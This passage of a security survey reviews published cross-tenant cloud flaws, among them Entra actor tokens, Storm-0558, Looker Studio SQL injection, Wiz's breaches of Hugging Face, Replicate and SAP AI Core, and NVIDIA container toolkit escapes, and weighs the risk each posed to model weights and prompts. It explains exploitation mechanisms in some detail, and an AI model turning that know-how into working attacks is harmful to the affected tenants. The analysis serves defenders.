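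But opening a port for a management tool that requires a password is ordinary use and hardly a mistake. It became dangerous because Microsoft's program did not require one. Microsoft had also chosen the program and installed it without telling the customer. The remote flaw therefore meets the definition wherever an Azure service had opened OMI to the network. The three other flaws don't meet it, because an attacker first needed access to the victim's machine.

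The agent came with a model developer's own machines, so a separate account would not have protected the developer. An attacker with root on a machine that runs a model can copy the weights. Network rules that kept the developer's GPU machines off the internet would have helped more, because an attacker would first have had to get into its internal network. Unlike ChaosDB, OMIGOD gave the attacker no list of customers and no keys to their data, so it was less severe in that respect.

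### AWS's emergency patch for Log4j

Like Microsoft, AWS installed powerful programs on customers' machines. In December 2021, after the disclosure of Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging component Log4j, AWS quickly released a hot patch that finds vulnerable Java programs and repairs them while they are running. From 17 December, Java packages on Amazon Linux, AWS's own version of Linux, installed the patch automatically. AWS also offered versions for Kubernetes clusters and for Bottlerocket, its hardened Linux for containers.

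The hot patch made container escape easy, as Avrahami, then at Palo Alto Networks, explained in *AWS's Log4Shell Hot Patch Vulnerable to Container Escape and Privilege Escalation* (2022). The patch treated any program called "java" as a candidate for repair. When it found one in a container, it ran the program twice, once to learn its version and once to apply the fix, both times as root and without the usual restrictions on a container's programs. Anyone who controlled a container could name a hostile program "java", and the hot patch would run it with enough power to take over the host. The attack worked even if the container ran no real Java software, and common precautions, such as running the container as an ordinary user, did not prevent it.

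AWS released fixes two days after Palo Alto Networks reported the problem, but the researchers got around them within the week. The final versions came out on 19 April 2022, four months after the report. *Hot Patches for Log4Shell Introduced Multiple Vulnerabilities in Amazon Web Services*, from the security company Tenable, lists two CVE numbers for the original flaws (CVE-2021-3100 and CVE-2021-3101) and two for the incomplete fixes (CVE-2022-0070 and CVE-2022-0071). Avrahami still thought the hot patch was worthwhile because it helped stop "countless attacks" at the height of Log4Shell.

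Unlike OMIGOD, the hot patch let an attacker escape from a container to its host. A container and its host usually belong to the same customer, so an escape did not normally cross from one AWS account into another. The flaw mattered most to companies that run other people's containers on machines rented from AWS. Their customers shared hosts and relied on containers to keep them apart. By weakening that isolation, AWS's hot patch created a cross-tenant risk for those customers, even though the boundary between AWS accounts held.

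### A token from one directory that worked in all the others

In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could become an administrator of almost any organization that uses Entra ID, the Microsoft login service that holds each customer's directory of users. The flaw, CVE-2025-55241, was that an old interface accepted a very powerful kind of token without checking which directory it came from.

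Microsoft's services use these "actor tokens" to communicate with one another, as Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all*. For example, when Exchange, the email service, needs something from another service on a user's behalf, it obtains an actor token, which is signed by Microsoft and allows the holder to act for other people. Exchange then puts this token inside a second, unsigned token that names the user. Anyone with an actor token can therefore fill in any name, as often as they like, for the 24 hours the token lasts. Microsoft had no way to revoke it sooner. The tokens also bypassed Conditional Access, the feature that lets a company require, say, an approved device or a second login step.

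Mollema got an actor token by adding a login credential to the identity that represented Exchange in his own test directory. The token should have worked only in that directory. While preparing a conference talk, he changed the outer token to name a different directory and sent it to Azure AD Graph, an older interface for reading and changing directories. He expected a refusal but got an error message that the user did not exist, which implied that the interface had accepted his token and searched the other directory. He tried again with the identifier of a real user in that directory and got the data he requested.

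An attacker would have needed only the target directory's identifier, which is public, and the internal number of one of its users. Microsoft assigns those numbers in sequence, and Mollema estimated that guessing one would take minutes to hours. Reading one from a guest account would have been quicker. When a company invites an outsider into its directory, the guest's entry includes their number in their employer's directory, so an attacker could read that number and use it to get into the employer's directory. Microsoft's own directory would have been among the first compromised, because its consultants are often guests in its customers' directories.

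Mollema estimated that someone could have used this route to gather what they needed for most of the world's Entra directories within minutes. He never ran the whole chain, but the separate steps worked when he tested them, only in his own directories, and he needed just two requests per directory. Microsoft's separate national clouds, which have their own signing keys, were probably the only exception.

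An attacker acting as an ordinary user could look up the Global Administrators, who have full control of a directory, and impersonate one of them. A Global Administrator can give themselves rights over every Azure subscription attached to the directory. Dividing work among several subscriptions would not have helped, because the same directory governs them all. Moving the most sensitive subscription to a separate directory would not have helped either, since the attacker could have entered that directory the same way. Unlike OMIGOD, this flaw could have exposed a developer's stored model weights even if none of the developer's machines accepted outside connections.

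### What the victim's logs would have shown

An attacker who only read the victim's directory would have left no trace that the victim could see, even after copying lists of users, security policies and the recovery keys for encrypted laptops. Microsoft kept no log of the actor tokens it issued, and any such log would have belonged to the attacker's directory anyway. Azure AD Graph did not log individual requests, except through a preview feature that Mollema had never seen a customer use.

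Changing something usually did create an entry in the victim's audit log. To get at email, files or virtual machines, an attacker would have had to make a change, such as creating a new administrator. The entry would have shown a real administrator's username next to the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search for this mismatch, which customers could run on their old logs. It excludes changes to groups, because some Microsoft products legitimately use actor tokens to make them.

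Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 July, three days after the report. In August it stopped customers from obtaining actor tokens for the old interface in the way Mollema had. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Customers cannot verify this, because reading a directory left nothing in their own logs. In a public notice on 4 September, Microsoft correctly told customers that they didn't need to do anything. SecurityWeek objected that such a notice disguised how serious the threat had been, and The Stack called the notice "bare-bones" for a flaw with a severity score of 9.

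Mollema blames the tokens as much as the missing check. If actor tokens had produced logs or been subject to customers' access rules, a bug in one old interface would have done less damage. Microsoft says it is removing such practices from its services, but Mollema complains that it has not said how many services still depend on them.

### Storm-0558: forged tokens in a real attack

Nobody is known to have exploited the actor-token flaw, but spies had already used a similar weakness to access government email. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the attack in detail. The Board, a US government body of officials and private experts, investigated major incidents. Its account is stronger evidence than most in this field because the Board had Microsoft's cooperation and no product to sell.

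Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. By May 2023, the group had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. The group could use it to forge login tokens with a valid Microsoft signature.

The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, because Exchange Online, which businesses and governments use, has different signing keys. But when Microsoft, at customers' request, created a single place to look up all its current keys, it did not properly update the software meant to distinguish consumer keys from business keys. Exchange Online then accepted tokens signed with either kind of key, so the stolen key worked for essentially any Exchange Online mailbox, much as the Cosmos Master Key could open any Cosmos DB account.

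The key was also past its planned retirement date of March 2021. Microsoft's business login system replaced keys automatically, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped after the procedure contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no alarm to warn them that an old key was still active.

The group read mail at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. Its targets included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, shortly before the secretary of state was due to visit Beijing. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board believes the group could also have entered other Microsoft applications that trusted the key.

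The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on 15 June. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, and few if any of the other victims had that licence. When the Commerce Department asked for its records, Microsoft could start the extra logging but could not recover data from the earlier weeks, because it had never kept it.

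### How the key was lost, and what the Board concluded

Microsoft does not know how Storm-0558 got the key. Its staff investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It soon realized it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and told the Board so in November, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. The company also suspects, without direct evidence, a link to a 2021 break-in, when the same group entered its corporate network through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought.

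The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It found that other large cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, which suggests that such failures are not inevitable in cloud services and that the choice of provider matters. The Board wanted providers to include basic security logs at no extra charge and to publish flaws in their systems even if customers have nothing to fix. Microsoft published a CVE entry for the actor-token flaw in 2025, but not for CosmosEscape the following year.

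Both attacks on Microsoft's login systems used a genuine signature to reach accounts it should not have covered. Exchange Online accepted a consumer signature for business accounts, and Azure AD Graph accepted a token from one customer's directory in another's. Storm-0558 had to steal a closely guarded key, while anyone who opened an Entra directory in 2025 could have obtained an actor token. The actor token flaw was arguably more dangerous, and it may have done no harm only because a researcher reported it before someone else found it.

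Storm-0558 is less clearly a cross-tenant flaw than Mollema's discovery, because the attack began with a theft. But Microsoft's software failed to distinguish between the keys, and the victims, who had done nothing wrong, could neither see nor correct the problems that let outsiders in.

### The confused deputy

Attackers can sometimes use a credential without stealing it, by tricking the service that holds it into acting for them. Security researchers call such a service a confused deputy, because it uses authority it got from one party on behalf of another. A hotel clerk who is allowed to open every guest's safe would make the same error by opening whichever one a caller asked for.

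Much cloud software has to act as a deputy, using permissions that a customer has given it. For example, a tool that draws charts from a company's database needs the company's permission to read that database. If an outsider slips an extra instruction into the tool's request, the database correctly allows it because it comes from a known service with valid credentials. Limiting each credential to one tenant would have limited the attacks on Cosmos DB, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the tool is using the correct tenant's credential on an outsider's behalf. The tool has to check who is making each request and what that person is allowed to request.

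### LeakyLooker: nine flaws in Google's chart builder

Tenable's *LeakyLooker* (2026) describes nine cross-tenant flaws in Looker Studio, a Google tool that turns data into charts and reports, which users can share by link. The tool connects to many data sources, including Google Sheets, Google's BigQuery and Spanner databases, and other databases such as PostgreSQL.

When somebody opens a report, Looker Studio writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and sends it to the data source so that the charts are up to date. The report's owner chooses whether the query runs with the owner's credentials or the viewer's, and Tenable found ways to misuse both options. The owner's credentials let a client see a sales chart without having access to the sales database, while the viewer's credentials limit each viewer to data they could already open.

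The viewer's browser sent Looker Studio a label for each column in a chart, and Looker Studio copied these labels into its query. Google filtered out suspicious characters, but Tenable got past the filters and could add its own query to a label. The database ran that query with the owner's permissions. A viewer of a public report could therefore reach data well beyond the report without any action by the owner. According to Tenable, this access extended across the owner's whole Google Cloud project.

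Another flaw was in the button for copying a report. If the owner had saved a password for a PostgreSQL or similar database, the copy kept it. The person who made the copy never saw the password but, as the copy's owner, could write their own queries and run them with it. Tenable used this to add a table to a test database, even though Looker Studio displayed an error message.

Tenable's researchers, acting as the attacker, created a report and altered the messages that set it up so that it pointed to a table in a test victim's project, which their own account could not read. They hid a query in a formula and shared the report. When the victim opened it, the query ran with the victim's permission.

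To get the data out, the researchers had made public tables in their own project, one for each letter and digit. The hidden query looked up the matching table for each character it found, and Google's logs for the project recorded each lookup. The researchers could reconstruct the victim's data by reading those logs in order.

Most of the remaining flaws were variations on these ideas. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cross-Tenant SQL Injection on Big Query and Spanner* describes a crafted link that made Looker Studio build a temporary report and run the attacker's query as soon as the victim clicked. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cross-Tenant Data Sources Leak With Hyperlinks* describes a flaw that leaked data from the victim's table by hiding it in a link's URL, and a third flaw used images in a similar way. Tenable also found ways to run custom queries on a victim's data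 source, infer data from frames and timing in the victim's browser, and run up the victim's BigQuery bill.

These flaws fit the definition of a cross-tenant flaw well. Owners had shared charts, which is what the product is for, but had not given anyone permission to change their databases. The attacks on viewers required a victim to open a report or a link, but users can't reasonably be expected to know that viewing a chart could give an attacker access to a database.

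Tenable reported the flaws in June 2025, and The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. Google has fixed them all, and customers had nothing to install because Google runs every copy of Looker Studio. Tenable, which sells cloud security, describes the possible damage in strong terms. Its tests show that the attacks worked, but in a real company an attacker could have done only what the impersonated owner or viewer was allowed to do.

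Model weights would have been hard to steal this way. Looker Studio can connect to Google's Cloud Storage, where a developer might keep them, but Tenable demonstrated its attacks on databases, and extracting a very large file one character at a time would be impractically slow. Records of users' conversations with a model would have been much easier to steal if a company kept them in BigQuery.

Tenable advises companies to check who can view their reports and to disconnect Looker Studio from data sources they no longer use. Disconnecting is more reliable because it removes the access an attacker could misuse.

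## AI hosting platforms that run customers' models as code

Platforms that host AI models often run customers' code by design. A customer uploads a model, the platform loads it onto a machine with a GPU, and people or other programs send the model requests over the internet. In 2024 Wiz reported that its researchers had started with ordinary uploads and broken the isolation between tenants on three of these platforms: Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models; Replicate, which runs models for software developers; and SAP AI Core, where customers of the business software company SAP train and run their models.

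### How a model file can contain a program

A model's weights are numbers that a file could store as a plain list, but many developers save them with pickle, a feature of the Python programming language that writes almost any object in a program's memory to a file and later rebuilds it. Because these objects vary so much, a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them as well as data, and those instructions can call functions chosen by the file's author. Python's official documentation warns that a malicious pickle file can execute arbitrary code while a program is loading it, so an attack can succeed even if the victim never queries the model.

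Pickle is still widely used. Monthly downloads from Hugging Face repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to research cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026). *DITTO* (2026) found more than 9,500 pickle files in a sample of recent, popular repositories, 9.3% of which contained at least one. Hugging Face's scanners had marked only 21 of these files as unsafe, so most pickle files in popular repositories are probably harmless.

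The scanners look for suspicious functions in a file, and their coverage has had large gaps. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) tested 13,466 files in unsafe formats and found that Hugging Face had flagged only 38% of them, mainly because its scanner ignored formats unrelated to pickle. Hugging Face has since added other scanners and partnered with the malware-checking service VirusTotal (2025).

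But a scanner mostly helps people who download models from strangers. It does little to protect the platform, because an attacker who has uploaded a hostile model will ignore the warning and run it. Wiz pointed out that in 2024 Hugging Face let users run pickle models on its machines even after its own scanner had flagged them as dangerous.

### What safer formats leave in place

Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights and a short header describing them, so loading it only requires copying numbers into memory. *PickleBall* (2025) notes that independent auditors have examined the format and that researchers consider it secure.

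A model whose weights are stored in Safetensors can still run code when it loads, because it also needs a program that defines how its layers fit together, and some developers supply their own. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines this accompanying code. Other formats mix data and code. Keras, a widely used machine learning library, had a flaw of this kind in a feature that lets a model's author define a layer with custom code (CVE-2024-3660).

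A safe file format does not protect a platform that lets customers submit whole programs. Replicate accepts models as containers, each with its own libraries and a small web server. Hugging Face builds applications from customers' instructions. Training also requires running code, since a training job is a program that reads data and adjusts weights. Only one of the attacks that Wiz described in 2024 used pickle, and the others would have worked just as well if every weight file had been in safetensors.

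So these platforms had to treat their customers' code as hostile and contain it, as Microsoft had to do with notebooks in Cosmos DB. They relied on containers in shared Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face's cluster ran on AWS and Replicate's on Google Cloud, but the boundary between cloud accounts didn't separate a platform's customers from each other, because their code all ran inside the platform's own cluster.

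### Hugging Face: from a model to the node's credentials

Wiz published its Hugging Face findings in April 2024. Its team included Ohfeld and Tzadik, who had found ChaosDB three years earlier. The team copied GPT-2, a freely available language model, added code to its pickle file and uploaded it as a private model. When they sent it a question through the Inference API, the service that lets visitors try models on the website, Hugging Face loaded the file and ran the code. The researchers then built a version that answered ordinary questions as GPT-2 would but ran any message containing a secret keyword as a command on the server.

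The code was running in a pod on EKS, Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes. From there the researchers could reach AWS's metadata service, which gave them the node's credentials. EKS lets a node exchange its AWS credentials for a Kubernetes token, because a node has to communicate with the cluster's management interface. The exchange requires the cluster's name, which the researchers failed to guess. But the node's default permissions let them list Hugging Face's machines, and a label on the machines contained the name.

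The token gave the researchers all of the node's permissions. They listed the pods in the cluster and read their own pod's secrets (stored passwords and keys). Wiz says this proved that an attacker could move further through the cluster.

Code in the pod sent an ordinary network request and received a response meant for the node, much as in ChaosDB. Wiz calls its methods container escape techniques, but the published steps don't include breaking out of the container.

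Wiz recommended using a newer version of the metadata service and limiting how many network hops its replies can make. With a low enough limit, a reply reaches the node but expires before it reaches a pod. Wiz had seen the problem so often that it had already built a public training exercise on it, and it describes the setting as a common misconfiguration or an insecure default. Hugging Face was responsible for configuring its cluster, but Amazon had chosen the default, so both share the blame.

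### Hugging Face: write access to other customers' applications

The other flaw was in Spaces, a service for hosting small AI applications. A customer supplies a Dockerfile, a list of steps for building and starting a container. Wiz first put its code in the step that starts the application, but the environment there was too restricted to be of much use. The researchers then moved their code to the earlier steps, which run while Hugging Face is building the container.

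The build machine was connected to an internal registry of images (packaged containers ready to run). The registry included other customers' images, and the build machine could download or overwrite any of them. An attacker could have replaced a customer's application with an altered copy, which Hugging Face would then have served to the application's users. Downloading an image would have exposed the customer's code and presumably any weights packaged with it. Wiz doesn't report doing either to a real customer. It recommended that platforms require a login even for internal registries and limit what each machine can do there.

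In its own post about the research, Hugging Face acknowledged "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments" and said it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit. It did not mention the registry or say whether Wiz could reach other customers' models. Hugging Face had become a user of Wiz's security products, and much of the post announces this partnership, so it had little reason to publicly dispute Wiz's description of the danger.

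In most of the rest, Hugging Face defends continuing to allow pickle. It considered both a ban and doing nothing, then chose to scan and label the files, promote safetensors, and strengthen the isolation around the places where models run. It complained that large technology and security companies had contributed little to a solution, and it did not rule out dropping pickle later. The stronger isolation matters most against an attacker who uploads a model to attack the platform, because it works even if the scanner misses the hostile file.

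### Replicate: a shared network and someone else's login

At Replicate the researchers uploaded a malicious container in the platform's own format, Cog, and ran it through the normal interface. They were root inside the container. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that this didn't get them far, because the pod had no special rights on its node and no identity with which to contact the cluster's management interface. (A later flaw in NVIDIA's software did let containers escape, as Ben-Sasson (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, explained in work that also involved Replicate.)

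Replicate had tried to keep credentials away from models by running a trusted program, called the director, in a separate container next to each model. The director communicated with the rest of Replicate and gave the model its instructions. This design is sensible and close to what Wiz would later recommend after CosmosEscape. But containers in the same Kubernetes pod share a network by default, and the model's container had permission to inspect and alter raw network traffic. The director's traffic was also unencrypted, so the researchers could read it.

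The director had an open connection to Redis, a database that Replicate used as a queue for customers' requests. Redis required a password that the researchers could not find, so they inserted commands into the director's connection. Redis ran the commands because the director had already logged in. The queue served many customers, so the director's login effectively gave access across the platform.

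Each request in the queue contained the customer's prompt, identifiers for the model, some information about the user and a web address for notifications about the result. Wiz targeted a request from another of its own accounts to avoid touching another customer's data. It took the request out of the queue, replaced the web address with that of a server it controlled, and put the request back. The server received the prompt and then the model's output. Wiz showed that it could also change the output.

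Other tenants could therefore have lost the privacy of their prompts and results, and could no longer have trusted the answers. According to Wiz, an attacker could also have queried customers' private models. Such queries are a serious intrusion and may reveal a good deal about a model and its training data, but they don't give the attacker a copy of the weights to keep after the platform fixes the flaw.

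Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024) agrees with Wiz's account of the mechanism and explains the mistake. The company knew it should encrypt its internal traffic but, having overlooked the shared network, believed that the separation between containers gave it time to do so.

On 2 February 2024, Replicate removed the permissions that let model containers tamper with network traffic, which was enough to stop the attack. This was just over two weeks after the first report and less than a day after Replicate took advice from Wiz. Replicate has also encrypted all internal traffic from model pods since 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone else had known about or exploited the flaw, though it does not say what it searched. Still, its post is more useful to outsiders than anything Microsoft published about CosmosEscape, because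 it explains which defences failed and why the engineers had relied on them.

### SAP AI Core: from a training job to the whole cluster

The attack on SAP AI Core went furthest. Wiz's *SAPwned*, published on 17 July 2024, begins with an ordinary customer account and training job. The customer writes a file describing the job, and SAP starts a pod to run it. Wiz could run any code in this pod without exploiting a vulnerability.

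SAP restricted the pod's network access with Istio, which filters traffic through a small program in a second container in the same pod. SAP also checked each job's settings before starting it and refused dangerous ones, such as running as root, but it missed two. One let the job see the processes in Istio's container, and through them a token for the central Istio server. The other let the job run under any user ID except root's.

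Istio exempts its own traffic from filtering, and the rules matched that traffic by Istio's user ID, 1337. The researchers ran their job as user 1337, so the restrictions didn't apply to it. SAP's filter was outside the customer's container, unlike the firewall rules in ChaosDB, but the exemption still depended on a user ID that the customer could choose.

Once past the filter, the researchers found that several internal services did not ask for a password:

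- A log collector called Loki disclosed its full configuration, which included keys to a storage bucket on AWS. The bucket held logs from customers' pods and from SAP's own services. SAP told Wiz that the service logs were not sensitive.
- Six shared file systems contained code and training data, in folders labelled with customers' identification numbers. Anyone who could reach them over the network could read and change the files.
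- Tiller, the server half of an old version of the Kubernetes installation tool Helm, revealed credentials for SAP's internal stores of container images and software packages. An attacker could have used them to plant malicious code in SAP's own products.

Tiller also accepted instructions to install software, so the researchers had it install a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster. An attacker with those rights could have entered other customers' pods, copied their models and data, or interfered with the models' output.

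An administrator could also read the secrets customers had given AI Core for fetching their data from elsewhere. Wiz retrieved its own account's secrets in readable form, including keys for AWS storage, an SAP database and an image library. The same query returned a key that gave access to read and change SAP's images on Google's registry.

These customer secrets may be the most worrying part for a company that relies on a separate cloud account. Suppose the company keeps its weights in its own AWS account, with correctly configured access policies, and gives SAP a key so that a job can read them. An attacker with that key could download the weights even though the account boundary was working as designed, because AWS would accept the key as valid. The permissions attached to the key would limit what the attacker could take, so a key restricted to one folder of training data would expose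 only that folder.

Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first on 16 February and replaced the relevant secrets, but on 28 February Wiz got around the fix using two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised, and argues that the incident would have been minor if the internal services had required a login. This seems right, because each service accepted requests from anything that could reach it, which left a single network filter to protect everything behind it.

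### Private weights, or prompts and outputs

Wiz presented the three cases together at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. In the summary of their talk, *Isolation or Hallucination?*, Ben-Sasson and Tzadik (2024) list private models, weights, datasets and prompts among the data they could reach, but do not link any of these to a particular platform. The written accounts allow a more precise comparison.

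| Finding | Other tenants' private weights | Other tenants' prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Inference API | Wiz claims access; its published steps end with secrets from its own pod | No access described |
| Hugging Face, build registry | At most, weights packed into an application's image; no test described | Possible if an attacker replaced an application; no test described |
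| Replicate | No access to the files, though an attacker could have queried private models | Yes: Wiz read a prompt and output and showed it could change the output, using its own accounts |
| SAP AI Core | Within reach of a cluster administrator; Wiz listed customers' files but does not describe opening a model | An attacker could have manipulated models' output; no test described |

None of these accounts shows Wiz copying another customer's weights, but that proves little because responsible researchers would avoid doing so. Wiz's descriptions of how much it accessed vary. Its blog post on Hugging Face mostly uses "could", while a short entry in its incident database says the team accessed other customers' models, applications and datasets. Ben-Sasson made a stronger claim in an interview for TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), saying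 "we accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts".

The claim is easiest to believe for SAP, where the researchers had administrator access to the cluster and could see lists of customers' files. It is plausible for Hugging Face but harder to check, because the public account leaves out what the secrets gave access to. For Replicate, nothing published supports a claim about weights. A customer worried mainly about its users' conversations would rank the three differently, because Wiz demonstrated a way to read them only on Replicate.

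Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told TechTarget that containers are not a secure enough barrier between tenants. In these attacks, though, the researchers mostly bypassed the containers instead of breaking out of them, using a metadata service, a build registry, a shared network and a badly chosen exemption. Putting each model in its own virtual machine would have stopped the attack on Replicate if it had also separated the model's network from the director's. Hugging Face's registry would still have been exposed, because it gave too much access to anyone who could connect.

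### The same weaknesses in 2026

Two years later Metabase, a company outside the AI business, made nearly the same mistake as Hugging Face. Its cloud service, Metabase Cloud, hosts a tool for analysing company data and gives each customer a separate pod. In *Hacking Metabase Cloud*, Jaiswal and Maini describe how they ran their own code in their pod through a flaw in the way Metabase imported database settings. The flaw appears to be *CVE-2026-33725* in NVD, the US government's catalogue of software flaws. According to that entry, an attacker had to be an administrator of a Metabase installation, but on the cloud service Jaiswal and Maini could be administrators of their own.

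The two researchers reached AWS's metadata service from the pod, collected the node's credentials and exchanged them for a Kubernetes token. Kubernetes lets a node read the secrets of every pod it runs, on the assumption that anyone who controls the node already controls its pods. The researchers could therefore read the settings of 24 other tenants' pods, including database passwords. Metabase noticed the activity in its logs and contacted the researchers.

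Jaiswal and Maini, whose company Hacktron sells security testing, at first assumed that the keys they had found gave full control of the other customers' installations. They later published a correction. The keys for Metabase's own interface did not work, and they had not tried the database passwords, since that would have been unauthorized. According to Metabase, the passwords would not have given any further access. Metabase has fixed both the import flaw and the cluster's configuration. (The flaw that an attacker used against Metabase Cloud customers in August 2026, described by Al-Sakran (2026), in *August 2026 Security Vulnerability*, was a different one.)

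Dify, a popular open-source platform for building chatbots and other AI applications, had flaws that didn't involve running code. *DifyTap* (Shani and Zaban, 2026) describes four, three of which affected other tenants on Dify's multi-tenant cloud service. The worst was in tracing, a feature that sends a record of an application's conversations to a monitoring tool. Dify did not check whether the person changing the tracing settings belonged to the tenant that owned the application, so an attacker could direct the records of any public chatbot to their own monitoring account and keep receiving every message and reply.

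The researchers' company, Zafran, says in its summary that this required no authentication, but its technical explanation and OSV's *CVE-2026-41947* (2026) both describe an attacker with a Dify account. On the cloud service the difference hardly matters, because anyone can sign up. Another missing check let any account holder read the first 3,000 characters of another tenant's document if they knew its long random identifier. The remaining cross-tenant flaw let outsiders send requests to an internal service that manages plug-ins. It has a severity score of 9.4, but Shani and Zaban acknowledge that in practice it mainly exposed performance data.

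Dify received the first report in December 2025 and completed the fixes with version 1.15.0 in June 2026. The flaws exposed conversations and documents, but there is no sign that they gave access to model weights. The tracing and document flaws arose because Dify's code did not check that the tenant making a request owned the data. Stronger containers would not have prevented these flaws, because the attacker never left the application.

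## Container escapes through NVIDIA's GPU toolkit

In most of the attacks on AI hosting platforms, the researchers bypassed container isolation without breaking out of a container. Since 2024, however, researchers have found several flaws that let a hostile container break out, all in a widely used NVIDIA tool that connects containers to GPUs.

### How a container gets a GPU

A container normally has no access to the GPU of the machine it runs on. To use it, the container needs access to the device and driver software that matches the host's. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of open-source programs, provides both. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, it is meant to work with any container runtime, the software that starts containers.

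Docker, a system for running containers, normally hands each new container to a runtime called runc. Wiz explains that the toolkit makes itself Docker's default runtime when installed. It then adds an extra step, called a hook, to each container's instructions before passing them to runc. Runc builds most of the container and then calls the hook, which puts the GPU's device files, libraries and tools inside. Runc applies the remaining security restrictions only after the hook has run, and then starts the customer's program.

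The hook runs on the host with high privileges because a container cannot give itself access to hardware. But it processes files from the container's image, and on a hosting platform a customer may have built that image. The hook therefore handles potentially malicious input before all the container's protections are in place. A crafted image can exploit the hook before any of the customer's own code starts.

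### One component on many clouds

Wiz found the first of these flaws after its work on Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP. Its researchers had wanted to know whether customers who share a GPU could use it to reach each other's models, but they put that question aside when they saw how many opportunities the toolkit offered for a container escape.

The toolkit comes pre-installed on many AI platforms and machine images, and NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs it automatically across Kubernetes clusters. A flaw in the toolkit therefore affects every provider that runs it, whereas the flaws in Cosmos DB and Looker Studio each affected one company's service. NVIDIA can fix the code centrally, but each provider still has to install the fix. After the first flaw, AWS had to release new machine images for EKS and a new version of Bottlerocket (Wiz, 2024).

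As with AWS's hot patch for Log4j, an escape lets an attacker reach other tenants only if they share the machine. If a company rents the whole machine, a hostile image can still do serious damage, but only to that company.

In September 2024, Wiz said the first flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments. SecHub's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw could allow access to the underlying host* gives another Wiz figure, 33%, from an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments. These percentages appear to count environments that contained a vulnerable toolkit, whether or not they let strangers run containers on shared machines. The share that did was probably far smaller, since relatively few companies offer that service.

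### CVE-2024-0132: a gap between check and use

The first flaw was in how the toolkit handled compatibility libraries. An image can include its own libraries for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, in case the host's versions don't suit it. The toolkit looked for these libraries in a particular folder of the image and mounted each one in a second folder, so that the file appeared there as well. Both folders were supposed to be inside the container, and the toolkit checked that none of the paths led outside it.

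The toolkit made this check for all the files before mounting them one by one. Wiz built an image in which the first mount replaced the contents of the original folder. This changed the second item on the list from an ordinary file into a link to the root of the host's file system. The toolkit did not repeat the check, so it mounted all the host's files inside the container. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

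At first the attacker could only read the host's files, which would already have been enough to copy any unencrypted model weights on its disks. But Docker receives commands through a socket, a special file that programs use to communicate, and on Linux a program can send messages through a socket even if the file system around it is read-only. Wiz used Docker's socket to start a new container with full control of the host.

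The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's substitute kernel, which many providers use to isolate containers more strongly. Wiz confirmed that the toolkit would mount the host's files inside a gVisor container, although the final step through Docker's socket needed adjusting on some versions of Linux. A substitute kernel is of limited help if a trusted program on the host gives the container access to the host.

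Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a corrected version on 26 September.

### CVE-2025-23359: the incomplete fix

NVIDIA's security team then discovered that the September fix was incomplete, so Wiz withheld the technical details until February 2025. Trend Micro, another security company, also found the fix incomplete. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 11 February gave the remaining flaw its own number, CVE-2025-23359, and announced a new version. RedGem's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* lists its severity score as 8.3, compared with 9.0 for the original flaw.

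A provider that installed every update the day it came out was therefore still vulnerable for four and a half months, and may well have believed it was safe. Wiz had good reason to keep quiet, since publishing the method would have helped attackers before a working fix existed. But its silence meant customers could not protect themselves by choosing a provider that updated promptly.

Other container escapes became public in the same period. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.17.0 mention a bug (CVE-2024-0134) in which links created while a container was starting could lead outside it. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0135* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes another bug, with a severity score of 7.6, that let a crafted image modify a program on the host.

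### NVIDIAScape: a hook that trusted the image's settings

Wiz researchers demonstrated CVE-2025-23266, which they called NVIDIAScape, at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking competition in May 2025. They won $30,000 for it, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA published a fix on 15 July, and Wiz explained the flaw two days later.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a hook that set up CUDA compatibility and ran with high privileges on the host. A container image can define environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. Hooks of this type inherit those variables unless their developer prevents it, and NVIDIA had not. One standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library as it starts. An attacker could set this variable in the image and include a hostile library there. The hook used the container's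 files as its working folder, so it loaded the library and ran the attacker's code as root on the host.

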